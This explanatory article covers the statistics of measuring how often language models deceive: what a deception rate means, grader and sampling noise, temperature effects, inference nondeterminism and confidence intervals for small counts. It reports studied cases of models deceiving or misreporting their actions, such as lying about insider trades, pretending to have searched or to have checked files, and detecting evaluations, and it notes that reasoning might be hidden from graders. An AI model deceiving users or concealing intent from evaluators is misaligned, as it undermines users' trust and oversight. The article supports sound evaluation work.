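# How reliable are measured rates of AI deception? Sampling noise, small samples and rare events

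## What a deception rate measures and where its uncertainty comes from

A deception rate is the share of test runs in which an AI model deceives, under a stated definition of deception. Researchers measure it mostly in large language models, programs that learn to write from vast amounts of text and, increasingly, act through software tools. Developers and outside researchers use the rates to compare models, check whether a change in training helped, and judge the risks of a release.

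Suppose a study reports that a model deceived in 3 of 100 runs, a rate of 3%. That rate describes one batch of tests, but readers usually want to know how often the model deceives in situations of this kind, or how often it will deceive the people who use it.

### How a study arrives at 3 out of 100

Researchers begin by writing or collecting scenarios, which are test situations that each include a prompt, tools and an opportunity to deceive. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) describes a scenario that several studies have reused. The model plays a trading bot and receives an insider tip. If it trades on the tip, its boss asks whether it had inside information.

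The researchers run the model through the scenario at fixed settings, including the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each next token (a word or a piece of a word). One complete run, from first input to last output, is called a rollout. A grader, which may be a person, a fixed rule or a second language model, then labels each rollout deceptive or honest. The measured deception rate is the average of these labels, with deceptive counted as 1 and honest as 0.

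*Confidently Deceptive* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2026) applied this procedure to three existing scenario sets. GPT-5-Nano, a small OpenAI model, graded each rollout by reading the question, the tested model's written reasoning, its answer and the expected answer. Under the same neutral instruction, the open-weight model GLM-4.7-Flash deceived in 1% of rollouts on ThoughtCrime (100 ethically charged choices between two options), 22% on MASK (334 items on known facts and disinformation) and 57% on DeceptionBench (300 scenarios with conflicting motives and outside pressure). Only the scenarios differed, so a deception rate describes a model on a particular set of scenarios, and the 22% figure is incomplete without naming MASK.

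### What counts as deception

Most studies count an output as deceptive if it is false or misleading and the model has reason to know it is false. Many also count covert actions, where the model does one thing while presenting it as another. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues track a covert action they call calculator hacking, in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search.

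Beyond this core, definitions differ, even among philosophers. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) reports that some philosophers hold that deception must be intentional. Others think a speaker can deceive without believing the statement is false, or by saying nothing to correct someone's mistaken belief.

How many responses count as deceptive depends on the definition. A model might tell a user it has checked a file it never opened, while its reasoning shows no plan to mislead. The rubric in *ASSERT* (2026) counts this as deception because it covers any material misrepresentation, including of the system's own actions. It leaves out intent on the grounds that a transcript does not reveal it. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) requires a deliberate attempt to create or maintain a belief that the model itself considers false, so this case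 would probably not count. *Telling FIBS* (2026) targets "knowing falsehoods", so the case counts if the model believed its statement was false, whatever it was trying to achieve. *ASSERT* also counts a reply in which every sentence is true but a missing fact misleads the reader, while *Telling FIBS* does not.

Smith and colleagues worry about systems that might scheme against their developers, so they look only for systematic attempts to cause a false belief in order to bring about some outcome. Asad and colleagues exclude ordinary errors, openly harmful behavior that involves no deception, and deceptive plans the model considered but rejected. Their grader also labels a rollout non-deceptive when the evidence is insufficient, which lowers the measured rate. Given the same 100 rollouts, one grader could correctly label 10 deceptive under a broad rubric while another correctly labels 1 deceptive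 under a strict rubric.

### The quantity behind the count

A language model chooses its tokens partly at random, so the same scenario can end in deception one time and honesty the next. Each scenario therefore has a probability of producing deception in a single run at fixed settings. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "elicitation probability" for this chance, whatever the behavior being measured. The researchers sampled the same prompts repeatedly and found that many had elicitation probabilities above zero but below 0.01, so even a prompt that the model refuses on most attempts can sometimes produce a harmful answer.

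Write p(s) for the elicitation probability of scenario s. The deception rate R is the average of p(s) over a population of scenarios. For a population of n equally weighted scenarios,

R = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n

Nobody observes R or any of the p's directly. The study observes 100 labels, and their average, 0.03, is an estimate of R.

A measured deception rate can describe either the scenarios tested or the wider population of similar scenarios. *New Report* (February 2026), from the US standards agency NIST, makes this distinction for accuracy on question-and-answer tests. It defines "benchmark accuracy" as performance on exactly the questions in the test, and "generalized accuracy" as performance across the wider universe of similar questions. In the first sense, 3% estimates how often the model deceives in these 100 scenarios. In the second, it estimates how often the model deceives in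 scenarios of this kind, and the uncertainty is larger because the 100 are only a sample. Two models can differ significantly on the first measure but not on the second. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) argues that the quantity of interest is the average over the unseen "question universe". For deception that is usually right, since few people care how a model behaves in one particular scenario, such as a fictional trading bot, except as evidence of how it behaves in others.

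### Five sources of variation

The first source of uncertainty is token sampling. If a model's elicitation probability were 0.03 in every scenario, a team that reran the same 100 scenarios, once each, would get three deceptive rollouts on average. Anything from one to five would be ordinary, and about one rerun in twenty would produce none.

The choice of scenarios is a separate source. Imagine a second model that always deceives in 3% of scenarios and never in the rest. If the 100 scenarios include three of the bad ones, every rerun gives exactly three, and the figure looks perfectly stable. A different 100 from the same population might include one bad scenario, or six. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the first kind of variation prediction noise and the second data noise, and adds them:

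total variance = variance of p(s) across scenarios + average of p(s) × (1 − p(s))

The sum is 0 + 0.0291 for the first imaginary model and 0.0291 + 0 for the second. With one rollout in each of 100 scenarios, the total uncertainty about R is the same for both models, and the team would need repeated rollouts of each scenario to tell which of the two it has.

The grader is another source of uncertainty. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) reports a test of harmful answers, not deception, in which one grader model was given twelve versions of its instructions. DeepSeek V3's measured rate of harmful answers ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, depending on the version. Across the tested models, most of the variation appeared even among versions that differed only in surface wording.

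*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) reports that, on 141 responses from a safety benchmark, the choice among three grader models accounted for 43.8% of the variance. Prompt wording by itself accounted for less than 0.5%, though its interaction with the grader added 12.4%. This result and the previous one differ on which feature of a grader matters most, so a team has to check its own grader. Grader error can especially distort low deception rates, because nearly all the rollouts are honest and a grader can flag them by mistake.

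Randomness in training, such as the order of the data, adds uncertainty when a claim is about a training method. Finding that a model deceived in 3 of 100 rollouts describes one finished set of weights, while a claim that a training recipe brings deception down to 3% covers every model the recipe might produce. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), the same small model with the same data and settings ended with a harmfulness score of either 0.73 or 0.82, depending on the random seed, which was the most extreme case in the study. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a similar check on accuracy scores, where variation between training runs was roughly twice as large as the error bar that studies usually quote.

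The last source of uncertainty is the gap between tests and real use. Developers build tests around misbehavior they have already seen or predicted, as OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) points out, so the scenarios are a skewed sample of what users do. Models can also tell tests from real use. Williams and colleagues asked a separate copy of GPT-5.2 to classify complete rollouts as tests or real traffic. It classified at least 98.9% of rollouts as tests in every group of traditional evaluations, against 5.4% of real conversations. These figures measure what a model can detect when asked, not how often it raises the possibility unprompted. In the tests for scheming, the tested model's own reasoning mentioned an evaluation in 26.8% of rollouts.

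Differences between tests and real use can distort the rate in either direction. A model may behave better when a scenario looks like a test, or it may deceive more because it treats an artificial scenario as fiction and plays a role. Smith and colleagues suspect that some MASK results reflect such role-play. In one example, Gemini 2.5 Pro was cast as a secret service agent who has to reassure the President, and it wrote stage directions about its own posture and steady voice between the lines of dialogue. Some developers have begun to measure rates on real conversations instead.

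### Chance error and systematic error

Collecting more data does not reduce the uncertainty from all five of these sources. JCGM, the international committee behind the standard vocabulary of measurement, defines random error as the part of measurement error that "in replicate measurements varies in an unpredictable manner". Systematic error is the rest, which stays constant or changes predictably. Seryakov gives a physicist's example in *The Missing Error Bars in AI Research That Nobody Talks About*. When someone measures the side of a cube many times, the average settles toward a stable value. But Seryakov once bought two rulers whose centimeters had different lengths, and repeating the measurement with just one of them would never have revealed the fault.

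The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and its true value that chance alone produces. For 3 deceptive rollouts in 100 independently drawn scenarios, it is about 1.7 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval is a range computed by a method that would capture the true value in 95% of repeated studies, though any single interval either contains it or does not. Small counts like this one need a method other than the common shortcut of going about two standard errors to each side of the estimate. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) show in *Position* that the shortcut fails on small test sets.

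An interval reflects only the sources of variation included in its calculation. One computed from reruns of the same 100 scenarios reflects variation from token sampling but not from the choice of scenarios. For the second imaginary model above, that interval would have zero width.

| Source of variation | What reduces it |
|---|---|
| Token sampling | More rollouts |
| Choice of scenarios | More scenarios from the same population |
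| Grader error | Checks against trusted labels; several graders, in part |
| Training run | New training runs with other seeds |
| Gap between test and real use | Scenarios closer to real use |

Making the same study bigger reduces only the uncertainty in the first two rows. A grader's errors are partly random, since a grader may label the same rollout differently on two readings, and that part does average out, but a steady tendency to flag honest rollouts does not. Averaging over several graders reduces the errors particular to each, but not the ones they share.

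More data can make a confidence interval more misleading. Messing simulated studies with data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers, and computed ordinary 95% intervals from one grader with one prompt. The target was the average over three graders and five prompt wordings. With 100 comparisons, the intervals contained that average about as often as they should, but with 2,000 they contained it only 78% of the time, because the extra comparisons narrowed the intervals around one grader's judgments.

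### Why deception is harder to count than wrong answers

Much of the statistical advice on testing language models comes from exams with an answer key. Deception is usually rarer than a wrong answer, and its rarity alone makes the relative error large. If a model gets half the answers right on a 100-question exam, the standard error is 5 points, a tenth of the score. If a model deceives in 3 of 100 trials, the standard error is 1.7 points, more than half the measured rate.

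Adding scenarios is the natural remedy, but they take a lot of work to build. Each needs a believable situation, a motive or at least an opportunity to deceive, and often working tools. OpenAI reports that custom prompt sets take significantly more manual effort than replaying past conversations. Reusing another team's scenarios also takes work. Smith and colleagues warn that a scenario that works for one model may produce quite different behavior in another, so someone has to read the rollouts and adapt it.

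The hardest problem is deciding whether to label a response deceptive, because that depends on what the model knew or intended. Smith and colleagues compare an opossum that plays dead by instinct with a poker player who bluffs because of what the opponent will think. A model that gives wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice may be closer to the opossum. Prompts can also change what a model believes. When the researchers told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a Chinese model, it maintained this so firmly that they consider the claim closer to a sincere statement than a lie.

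They found a third problem with a question about viruses. The user says that a correct answer will help build a bioweapon and demands a single letter. Google's Gemma 3 27B frequently gave a letter and then kept writing. In one reply, it chose a wrong letter and added that it was deliberately trying to disrupt the user's goal. Scoring against an answer key would count that reply as deceptive, even though the model had told the user what it was doing.

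Many graders therefore rely on the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. If the reasoning states a plan to mislead, a label of deceptive is fairly reliable. But a grader that relies on the reasoning alone will record a rollout as honest if the model deceives without writing down its intent. Williams and colleagues think models' reasoning is still open enough for this method to work in general, but they expect that future models may reason less legibly or learn to obscure their intent. The measured rate could then fall even if models deceived as often as before.

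## Sampling temperature and variation between repeated runs

The probability that a scenario elicits deception changes with the sampling temperature, so a team that lowers the temperature to get steadier results also changes what it is measuring. Even at temperature zero, repeated runs may produce different rollouts.

### How temperature changes the odds

Before each token, a language model computes a score, or logit, for every token it could write next. The sampling software divides these scores by the temperature T and turns them into probabilities. With m possible tokens whose logits are z₁ to zₘ, token i has probability

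P(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / [exp(z₁ / T) + exp(z₂ / T) + … + exp(zₘ / T)]

At T = 1, the software uses the model's scores unchanged. A lower temperature widens the gaps between scores, so the software picks the highest-scoring token more often, and a higher temperature narrows them. The formula is undefined at T = 0, so the software always picks the highest-scoring token, which is called greedy decoding.

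Suppose that a single token decides whether a model deceives, and that the honest token leads the deceptive one by 3 logits. With only these two options, the formula reduces to

P(deception) = 1 / (1 + exp(3 / T))

| Temperature | Probability of deception | Expected deceptive rollouts in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 47 |
| 0.7 | 1.4% | 14 |
| 0.5 | 0.25% | 2 or 3 |
| 0 | 0% | 0 |

The rate at T = 1 is 19 times the rate at T = 0.5, even though the model and the scenario are the same in every row. All four figures are correct, but they measure different quantities. If a team found 4.7% last year and 0.25% this year, it cannot attribute the drop to its new training method if it also halved the temperature. If the deceptive token led by 3 logits instead, lowering the temperature would raise the rate, from 95.3% at T = 1 to 100% at T = 0.

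Other sampling settings also affect the measured rate. Top-p sampling keeps tokens in descending order of probability until their combined probability reaches a threshold, and discards the rest. In the example at T = 1, the honest token alone has a probability of 95.3%, so a threshold of 0.95 removes the deceptive option.

### All or nothing at temperature zero

A real rollout contains hundreds or thousands of tokens, and no simple formula gives its chance of ending in deception, so researchers have to measure how that chance changes with temperature. In *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026) measured how temperature affects success at tasks rather than deception. They gave four models problems in coding, mathematics and reasoning about other people's beliefs, and typically drew 1,500 answers to each question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures. In nearly all the curves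 of success rate against temperature, the model either always succeeded at T = 0 and did worse as the temperature rose, or always failed at T = 0, did best at some higher temperature and then got worse.

Some of the curves that started at a zero success rate peaked at a temperature just above zero, so slight randomness was enough to turn constant failure into frequent success. A deception scenario with a curve like that would produce no deception under greedy decoding but frequent deception at a barely higher temperature.

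Under greedy decoding (T = 0), the model gives the same response to a scenario every time, apart from numerical noise, so its deception rate on each scenario is either 0% or 100%. This can lower or raise the overall rate. Suppose a test has 100 scenarios and a single token decides whether the model deceives in each. If all 100 resemble the two-option example, the rate is 4.7% at T = 1 and zero at T = 0. If the model instead has a 60% chance of deceiving at T = 1 in 10 of the scenarios and never deceives in the other 90, the rate rises from 6% at T = 1 to 10% at T = 0.

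In longer rollouts, greedy decoding may not produce the more common outcome. For example, a model might open its reply in one of three ways, with probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30%. If the most likely opening always leads to an honest answer and the other two always lead to a deceptive one, the model deceives in 60% of rollouts at T = 1 and in none at T = 0.

Some teams lower the temperature to reduce noise. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises against this unless the team wants to study the model at the new temperature. In one of its examples, a model answers true/false questions with a single token, and its chance of being right is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. At T = 0, each chance rounds to 0 or 1. This removes the variation from token sampling but triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4. With one sample per question, the total variance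 is 1/4 at both temperatures. Taking more samples per question reduces only the variation from token sampling, so it no longer helps at T = 0. In another example, where the chances run from 1/3 to 1, setting T = 0 also raises the average score from 2/3 to 3/4.

### Deception tests at more than one temperature

Few studies have varied the temperature in a test of deception. The most detailed comparison of temperatures is in an appendix to a paper on moral dilemmas by Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*. They used the insider-trading scenario and ran seven models 300 times at each of eleven temperatures from 0 to 1. They counted how often the models made the forbidden trade, not how often they then lied to the boss about it.

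DeepSeek V3.1 made the trade in 5.3% of rollouts at T = 0 and 53.3% at T = 0.6, then somewhat less often at higher temperatures. Qwen3 235B's rate rose from 1.7% at T = 0 to about 30% at T = 0.7 and above. Mistral Small 3.2 traded in 59% to 76% of rollouts at every temperature, and its rate declined slightly as the temperature rose. Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS 120B had rates indistinguishable from zero at every temperature. DeepSeek V3.1 would have appeared close to these three models in a test at T = 0 alone, but close to Mistral Small 3.2 in a test at T = 0.6.

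The model can lie about a trade only after making one, because otherwise the boss has nothing to ask about. Suppose a model lied in 80% of the rollouts in which it had traded, whatever the temperature. With DeepSeek's trading rates, its deception rate over all rollouts would rise from about 4% at T = 0 to about 43% at T = 0.6, even though it was no more likely to lie after a trade.

In *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies*, by contrast, the deception scores of the OpenAI models stayed largely the same between T = 0 and T = 1. The test asks a model whether one person can contact another through a chain of acquaintances, then compares its answer with its answer to an easier follow-up question. The two results are compatible because the effect of temperature depends on how close in probability the honest and deceptive paths are in each scenario. Neither result shows whether temperature will matter in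 a new test.

Studies also differ in how they choose a temperature. *SWE-DeceptionBench* (2026), a test of deception in software engineering, used T = 0 for the models that allow it and the provider's default for the others. Its table of seven models can therefore include both rates from greedy decoding and rates from sampling. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* used T = 1 for every model, partly because OpenAI's o-series reasoning models allow no other temperature.

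That restriction is common among reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. According to AWS's reference page *Claude Fable 5.1*, requests must set the temperature to 1.0 or leave it unset. Users can still choose among five levels of reasoning effort, which may also affect the deception rate. In *GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user quotes an error message rejecting a temperature of 0.2 because the model supports only the default value of 1. If the same limit applied when Libert and colleagues tested GPT-5, its flat line does not show the effect of temperature.

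### Why temperature zero is not fully repeatable

At T = 0, DeepSeek V3.1 made the trade in 16 of 300 rollouts (5.3%). This is unexpected because greedy decoding of one fixed scenario should give the same result every time, for a rate of either 0% or 100%.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, explains how this can happen. Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each step, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0 because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A model's logits are computed from a vast number of such sums.

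Thinking Machines Lab found that the order of the additions changes mainly because servers process requests from many users together in batches, and the software splits up the sums differently for batches of different sizes. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, which no individual user can control. The resulting differences in the logits are tiny, but they can change which token comes first when two are nearly tied. The lab also found that a common explanation, that a graphics chip does many calculations at once and they finish in an unpredictable sequence, is not the main cause. If a server receives exactly the same set of requests, it produces exactly the same output.

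To see how often this happens, the lab asked Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of 0. It got 80 different texts, and the most frequent one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

The lab then rewrote the calculations so that the order of the additions no longer depended on the batch size, and all 1,000 texts came out identical. The change makes the model slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, the time to answer 1,000 requests rose from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) builds on this work and describes a repeatable mode in software that anyone can use to run open-weight models. A team that uses a commercial service generally can't control how the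 provider groups its requests. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and version of the graphics chips can also change a greedy output, so a second team with different hardware may not reproduce the first team's rollouts.

Repeatability does not make a deception rate more accurate, because a thousand identical rollouts of a scenario contain as much information as one. Without the repeatable mode, rollouts vary even at T = 0, but the variation comes from near-ties between candidate tokens and from server traffic. The 5.3% for DeepSeek V3.1 therefore partly reflects conditions on the server that day.

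Libert and colleagues repeated their runs of 300 rollouts six times at fixed temperatures. The rates varied by 3 to 10 percentage points, and they varied no less at T = 0 than at higher temperatures. Much of this variation could be chance. For a rate near 50%, the standard error with 300 independent rollouts is 2.9 points, and the rates from six such runs would typically span about 7 points.

### How an early difference grows

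A model picks each token based on everything it has written so far, so once two rollouts differ by a single word, the probabilities of all later tokens differ too. In an agent (a model that acts through software tools), one changed word can also lead to a different tool call, which returns other information.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, examined how repeated runs diverge, using 60,000 rollouts of coding agents. They ran each configuration ten times on the same 500 software problems. With one model, DeepSWE-preview, pairs of rollouts typically diverged at the 5th token at T = 1 and at the 56th token at T = 0. Greedy decoding (T = 0) delayed the split but did not prevent it, and even the 56th token is early in rollouts that run to thousands of tokens.

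In one case at temperature 0, two rollouts of Qwen3-32B shared their first 93 tokens, then one continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code". The first rollout searched a single file, put its fix in the wrong place and failed. The second searched the whole directory, found the right place and solved the problem.

Such splits were common enough to change the total score. The share of problems solved differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between the best and worst of ten identical runs, depending on the configuration, and the spread did not shrink at T = 0. In one setup, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of the problems on an average attempt. It would solve 52.9% at least once in five attempts and 15.5% in all five, so it would solve more than a third of the problems in some attempts but not others.

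Longer tasks with more decisions leave more room for variation between runs. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on office software, reports that a Qwen model scored 0.80 on an expense claim in one run and 0.10 in another. Scores varied most on tasks that involved several applications. Consistent scores can still be low, as with a Doubao model that scored 0.10 in all three runs.

These studies measured competence, but deception in an agent can depend on chance events early in a run in the same way. Suppose an agent has to report on a set of tests. If it happens to run them all, it has nothing to hide, but if it takes a shortcut in its first few steps, it later has to admit this or cover it up. A single rollout shows only one of these outcomes, so a scenario with many steps needs several rollouts to give an informative estimate of its elicitation probability.

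### Larsen's test of repeated refusals

The closest evidence on how deception rates vary with temperature and random seed, the number that fixes the sequence of random draws, comes from a study of refusals. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) gave 876 harmful requests to four small open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every request 20 times, with five seeds at each of four temperatures. Claude 3.5 Haiku labeled each answer as a refusal, partial help or full help. No study of comparable size has repeated deception scenarios over both temperatures and seeds.

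The table gives the share of requests for which the five answers at one temperature did not all receive the same label.

| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 9.2% | 12.0% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 15.4% | 17.6% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 20.1% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 22.8% | 18.4% |

Part of this variation comes from the grader. At T = 0, Qwen 2.5 gave five identical answers to 154 of the requests, and the grader still gave mixed labels to 9 of them. For Llama 3.1, it did so for only 1 of 643. The grader ran at a temperature of 1, which probably contributed. Using three labels also increases the variation. Over all 20 answers, an average of 24.9% of requests received more than one label, but only 11.4% did when Larsen counted partial help as refusal.

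Higher temperatures made the labels less stable without making the models more harmful overall. Models gave full help least often at T = 1, in 3.0% of answers. Larsen suspects that some answers at that temperature were too incoherent to help. A team that looked only at the average could miss that answers to more of the requests had become unpredictable.

For Llama 3.1, Larsen also checked how often a single answer's label matched the most common label among all 20 answers, using a different grader, Llama 3.1 70B. The labels matched 92.5% of the time. When Larsen compared answers only with others at the same temperature, the figure was 98.7% at T = 0 and 90.3% at T = 1. The T = 0 figure shows that one greedy answer predicts other greedy answers well, but not that it predicts what users will see at T = 1.

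Agreement with the most common label is also a weak standard for measuring a low rate. If a model gives harmful help in 30% of its answers to a request, the most common label is still "refusal", and a method that always returned that label would score perfectly while missing every harmful answer. Five seeds will often miss a rare outcome too. If a scenario has a 4.7% chance of deception, only about 21% of sets of five runs would include both deceptive and non-deceptive runs, while a set of 100 would almost certainly include both.

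Larger models may be more or less stable than these four, and deception may vary more or less than refusal. Larsen's numbers are a reason to repeat rollouts, but they should not be used to correct deception rates from other studies.

### How many rollouts per scenario

Repeating each scenario reduces the error from token sampling, but the benefit levels off. Take a population in which the model has a 30% chance of deceiving in one scenario out of ten and never deceives in the others, so the deception rate is 3%. The variance of p(s) across scenarios is 0.0081, and the average of p(s) × (1 − p(s)) is 0.021. If a team draws 100 scenarios and runs each one K times, the standard error is

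√[(0.0081 + 0.021 / K) / 100]

| Rollouts per scenario | Total rollouts | Standard error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1.71 |
| 2 | 200 | 1.36 |
| 5 | 500 | 1.11 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 1.01 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 0.91 |

Running five rollouts per scenario instead of one reduces the standard error by about a third. Increasing the number from 10 to 100 takes 9,000 more rollouts in total and reduces the standard error by a tenth of a point. More rollouts cannot reduce it below 0.90 points, because the remaining error comes from the choice of scenarios.

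Miller works through a case with scores spread evenly between 0 and 1. Compared with one sample per question, two samples cut the variance by a third, four by half and six by five-ninths. No number of samples can cut it by more than two-thirds. Miller recommends adding samples until the remaining variance within questions, 0.021 / K in the example above, is small compared with the variance between questions. A team needs a pilot study to estimate these two quantities for its own scenarios.

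The leveling off applies to claims about the wider population of scenarios. If a team cares only about the 100 scenarios it has, more rollouts keep reducing the error, which halves each time the number of rollouts quadruples. Large numbers of rollouts also help find outputs so rare that they appear only after thousands of samples.

When a model's answer is a single token, a team can skip the sampling and read the token's probability directly. In the two-option example, the team would see the 4.7% without having to sample a deceptive answer. As Miller notes, the method does not work when the model reasons before it answers, which rules it out for most deception tests.

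### Choosing a temperature

A test of how often a model deceives its users should use the same temperature, top-p threshold and reasoning effort as the deployed product. If customers can set the temperature themselves, no single value is right, but a developer can measure the rate at several common settings and weight each result by how much that setting is used.

To support a claim that a model avoids deception under a range of conditions, evaluators need to test it at several temperatures and report a separate rate for each. Testing only the two ends of the range can miss changes in between. DeepSeek V3.1 made the most trades at T = 0.6, and more than half of the increase for Qwen3 235B came between T = 0 and T = 0.3. An average over all temperatures could also hide a high rate at one of them.

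Comparing models at the same temperature removes one possible cause of a difference between them. That temperature has to be 1 if any of the models accepts only 1. Running each model at its default settings is also reasonable and compares the products as people use them, but part of any difference may come from those settings. Greedy decoding is most useful for reproducing and examining a particular rollout, preferably with software that gives repeatable results.

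Larsen recommends lower temperatures for safety-critical work because they make a model's decisions more consistent. A developer who follows this advice should first measure the deception rate at the lower temperature, because the model will deceive almost every time in a scenario where the greedy path leads to deception.

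## Confidence intervals for small counts and for zero observed cases

Several methods can turn a count such as 3 deceptive rollouts in 100 into a range of plausible deception rates, and with so few cases the choice of method matters. The calculations below treat rollouts as independent, as if a team had drawn 100 scenarios at random, run each once and graded every rollout correctly. Repeated rollouts of the same scenario break this assumption. In *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), a study of how language models play games, the intervals became about four times wider once the calculation accounted for trials that shared a setup.

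### The textbook interval

If p is the true deception rate, each label equals 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so its variance is p(1 − p). The average of n independent labels has variance p(1 − p)/n, and the square root of that is the standard error. According to the central limit theorem, the average of many independent labels roughly follows the bell-shaped normal distribution, which puts 95% of results within 1.96 standard errors of the true value. Nobody knows p, so the textbook method uses the measured rate p̂ in its place:

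p̂ ± 1.96 × √[p̂(1 − p̂) / n]

The Wald interval is the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For 3 cases in 100, the standard error is 1.71 percentage points and the interval runs from −0.3% to 6.3%. A negative rate is impossible, and so is a rate of zero, because three cases occurred. Cutting the interval off at zero would hide this problem, and the upper end would still be too low.

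The method goes wrong for two reasons. When the expected count is about three, the distribution is lopsided, because the count cannot fall below zero but can rise well above six. The method also computes the standard error from the measured rate, so a team that happens to see few cases gets both a low estimate and a narrow interval. One deceptive rollout in 100 gives an upper limit of 2.95%. With no deceptive rollouts in 100, the standard error is zero and the interval runs from 0% to 0%.

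Statisticians usually judge a method by its coverage, the share of repeated studies in which the interval contains the true rate. If the true rate is 1%, about 37% of tests with 100 rollouts would contain no deceptive rollout. Each of those tests would produce an interval from 0% to 0%, which misses the true rate, so the coverage of the "95%" interval is only 63%.

Larger samples help less than one might expect. In *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) calculated that, for a true rate of 0.5%, the coverage climbs to 94.5% at 591 trials and drops to 79.2% at 592. One case in 591 trials gives an upper limit just above 0.5%, while one case in 592 gives a limit just below it, so the interval from a study with exactly one case no longer contains the true rate.

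Many textbooks allow the Wald interval when the expected count is at least 5 or 10. Brown and colleagues object that nobody can check such a rule without knowing the true rate. They also show that coverage can still fall to 87.5% or lower in arbitrarily large samples when n × p × (1 − p) is at least 5, and to 92.6% or lower when it is at least 10.

### Wilson, Clopper-Pearson and Jeffreys intervals

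The Wilson interval keeps the normal distribution but stops using the measured rate to compute the standard error. For each candidate rate p, it takes the standard error that p would imply, and keeps p if the measured rate lies within 1.96 of those standard errors. Solving the resulting quadratic equation gives, with z = 1.96,

[p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

For 3 of 100, the interval runs from 1.0% to 8.5%. If the true rate were 8.5%, the standard error would be 2.8 points, and a result of 3% would lie 1.96 standard errors below it. The interval reaches further above 3% than below, as it should for a lopsided distribution.

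The Clopper-Pearson interval, often called the exact interval, does not use the normal distribution. For 3 cases in 100, its upper limit is 8.5%, the rate at which the chance of seeing 3 or fewer cases is 2.5%. Its lower limit is 0.6%, the rate at which the chance of seeing 3 or more is 2.5%.

The third method is Bayesian. It starts from a prior, a probability distribution describing the researcher's beliefs about the rate before the test, and updates it with the data to get a posterior distribution. The Jeffreys prior, a beta distribution with parameters ½ and ½, is a standard choice for someone who wants to assume little. After 3 deceptive and 97 honest rollouts, the posterior is a beta distribution with parameters 3.5 and 97.5, and its middle 95% runs from 0.9% to 7.8%.

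The table gives each interval for 3 of 100, along with its coverage in tests of 100 rollouts at two true rates.

| Method | Interval for 3 of 100 | Coverage if the true rate is 1% | Coverage if the true rate is 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | −0.3% to 6.3% | 63% | 80% |
| Wilson | 1.0% to 8.5% | 92% | 97% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0.6% to 8.5% | 98% | 99% |
| Jeffreys | 0.9% to 7.8% | 98% | 92% |

The Wald interval's coverage happens to be low at a true rate of exactly 3%, but it would be 94% at 2.9%. Coverage jumps up and down as the true rate changes for every method, because the count can only be a whole number.

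Only the Clopper-Pearson interval guarantees at least 95% coverage at every true rate and sample size. The Wilson interval's coverage is roughly 95% but sometimes dips lower. Brown and colleagues found that it falls to about 84% when the true rate is near 0.18/n, where n is the number of rollouts (0.18% for 100 rollouts). This dip occurs because a study that finds a single case gets a lower limit slightly above the true rate, so it does not make a model look safer than it is.

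If the prior is right, the particular Jeffreys interval calculated from a test has a 95% probability of containing the true rate. Many readers wrongly interpret confidence intervals this way. The Jeffreys interval's coverage is also close to 95% when averaged over all possible true rates, though not at each one. When a test finds no cases, its upper limit is too low. For 0 of 100 the limit is 2.5%, and Brown and colleagues suggest replacing it with the Clopper-Pearson limit of 3.6%.

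They call Clopper-Pearson "wastefully conservative" and recommend Wilson or Jeffreys for samples of 40 or fewer. For larger samples they prefer the Agresti-Coull method, which in its simplest form adds two cases and two non-cases to the data and then applies the textbook (Wald) formula. Three of 100 becomes 5 of 104, and the interval runs from 0.7% to 8.9%. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) finds Clopper-Pearson intervals only modestly wider and describes all of these methods except Wald as reasonable.

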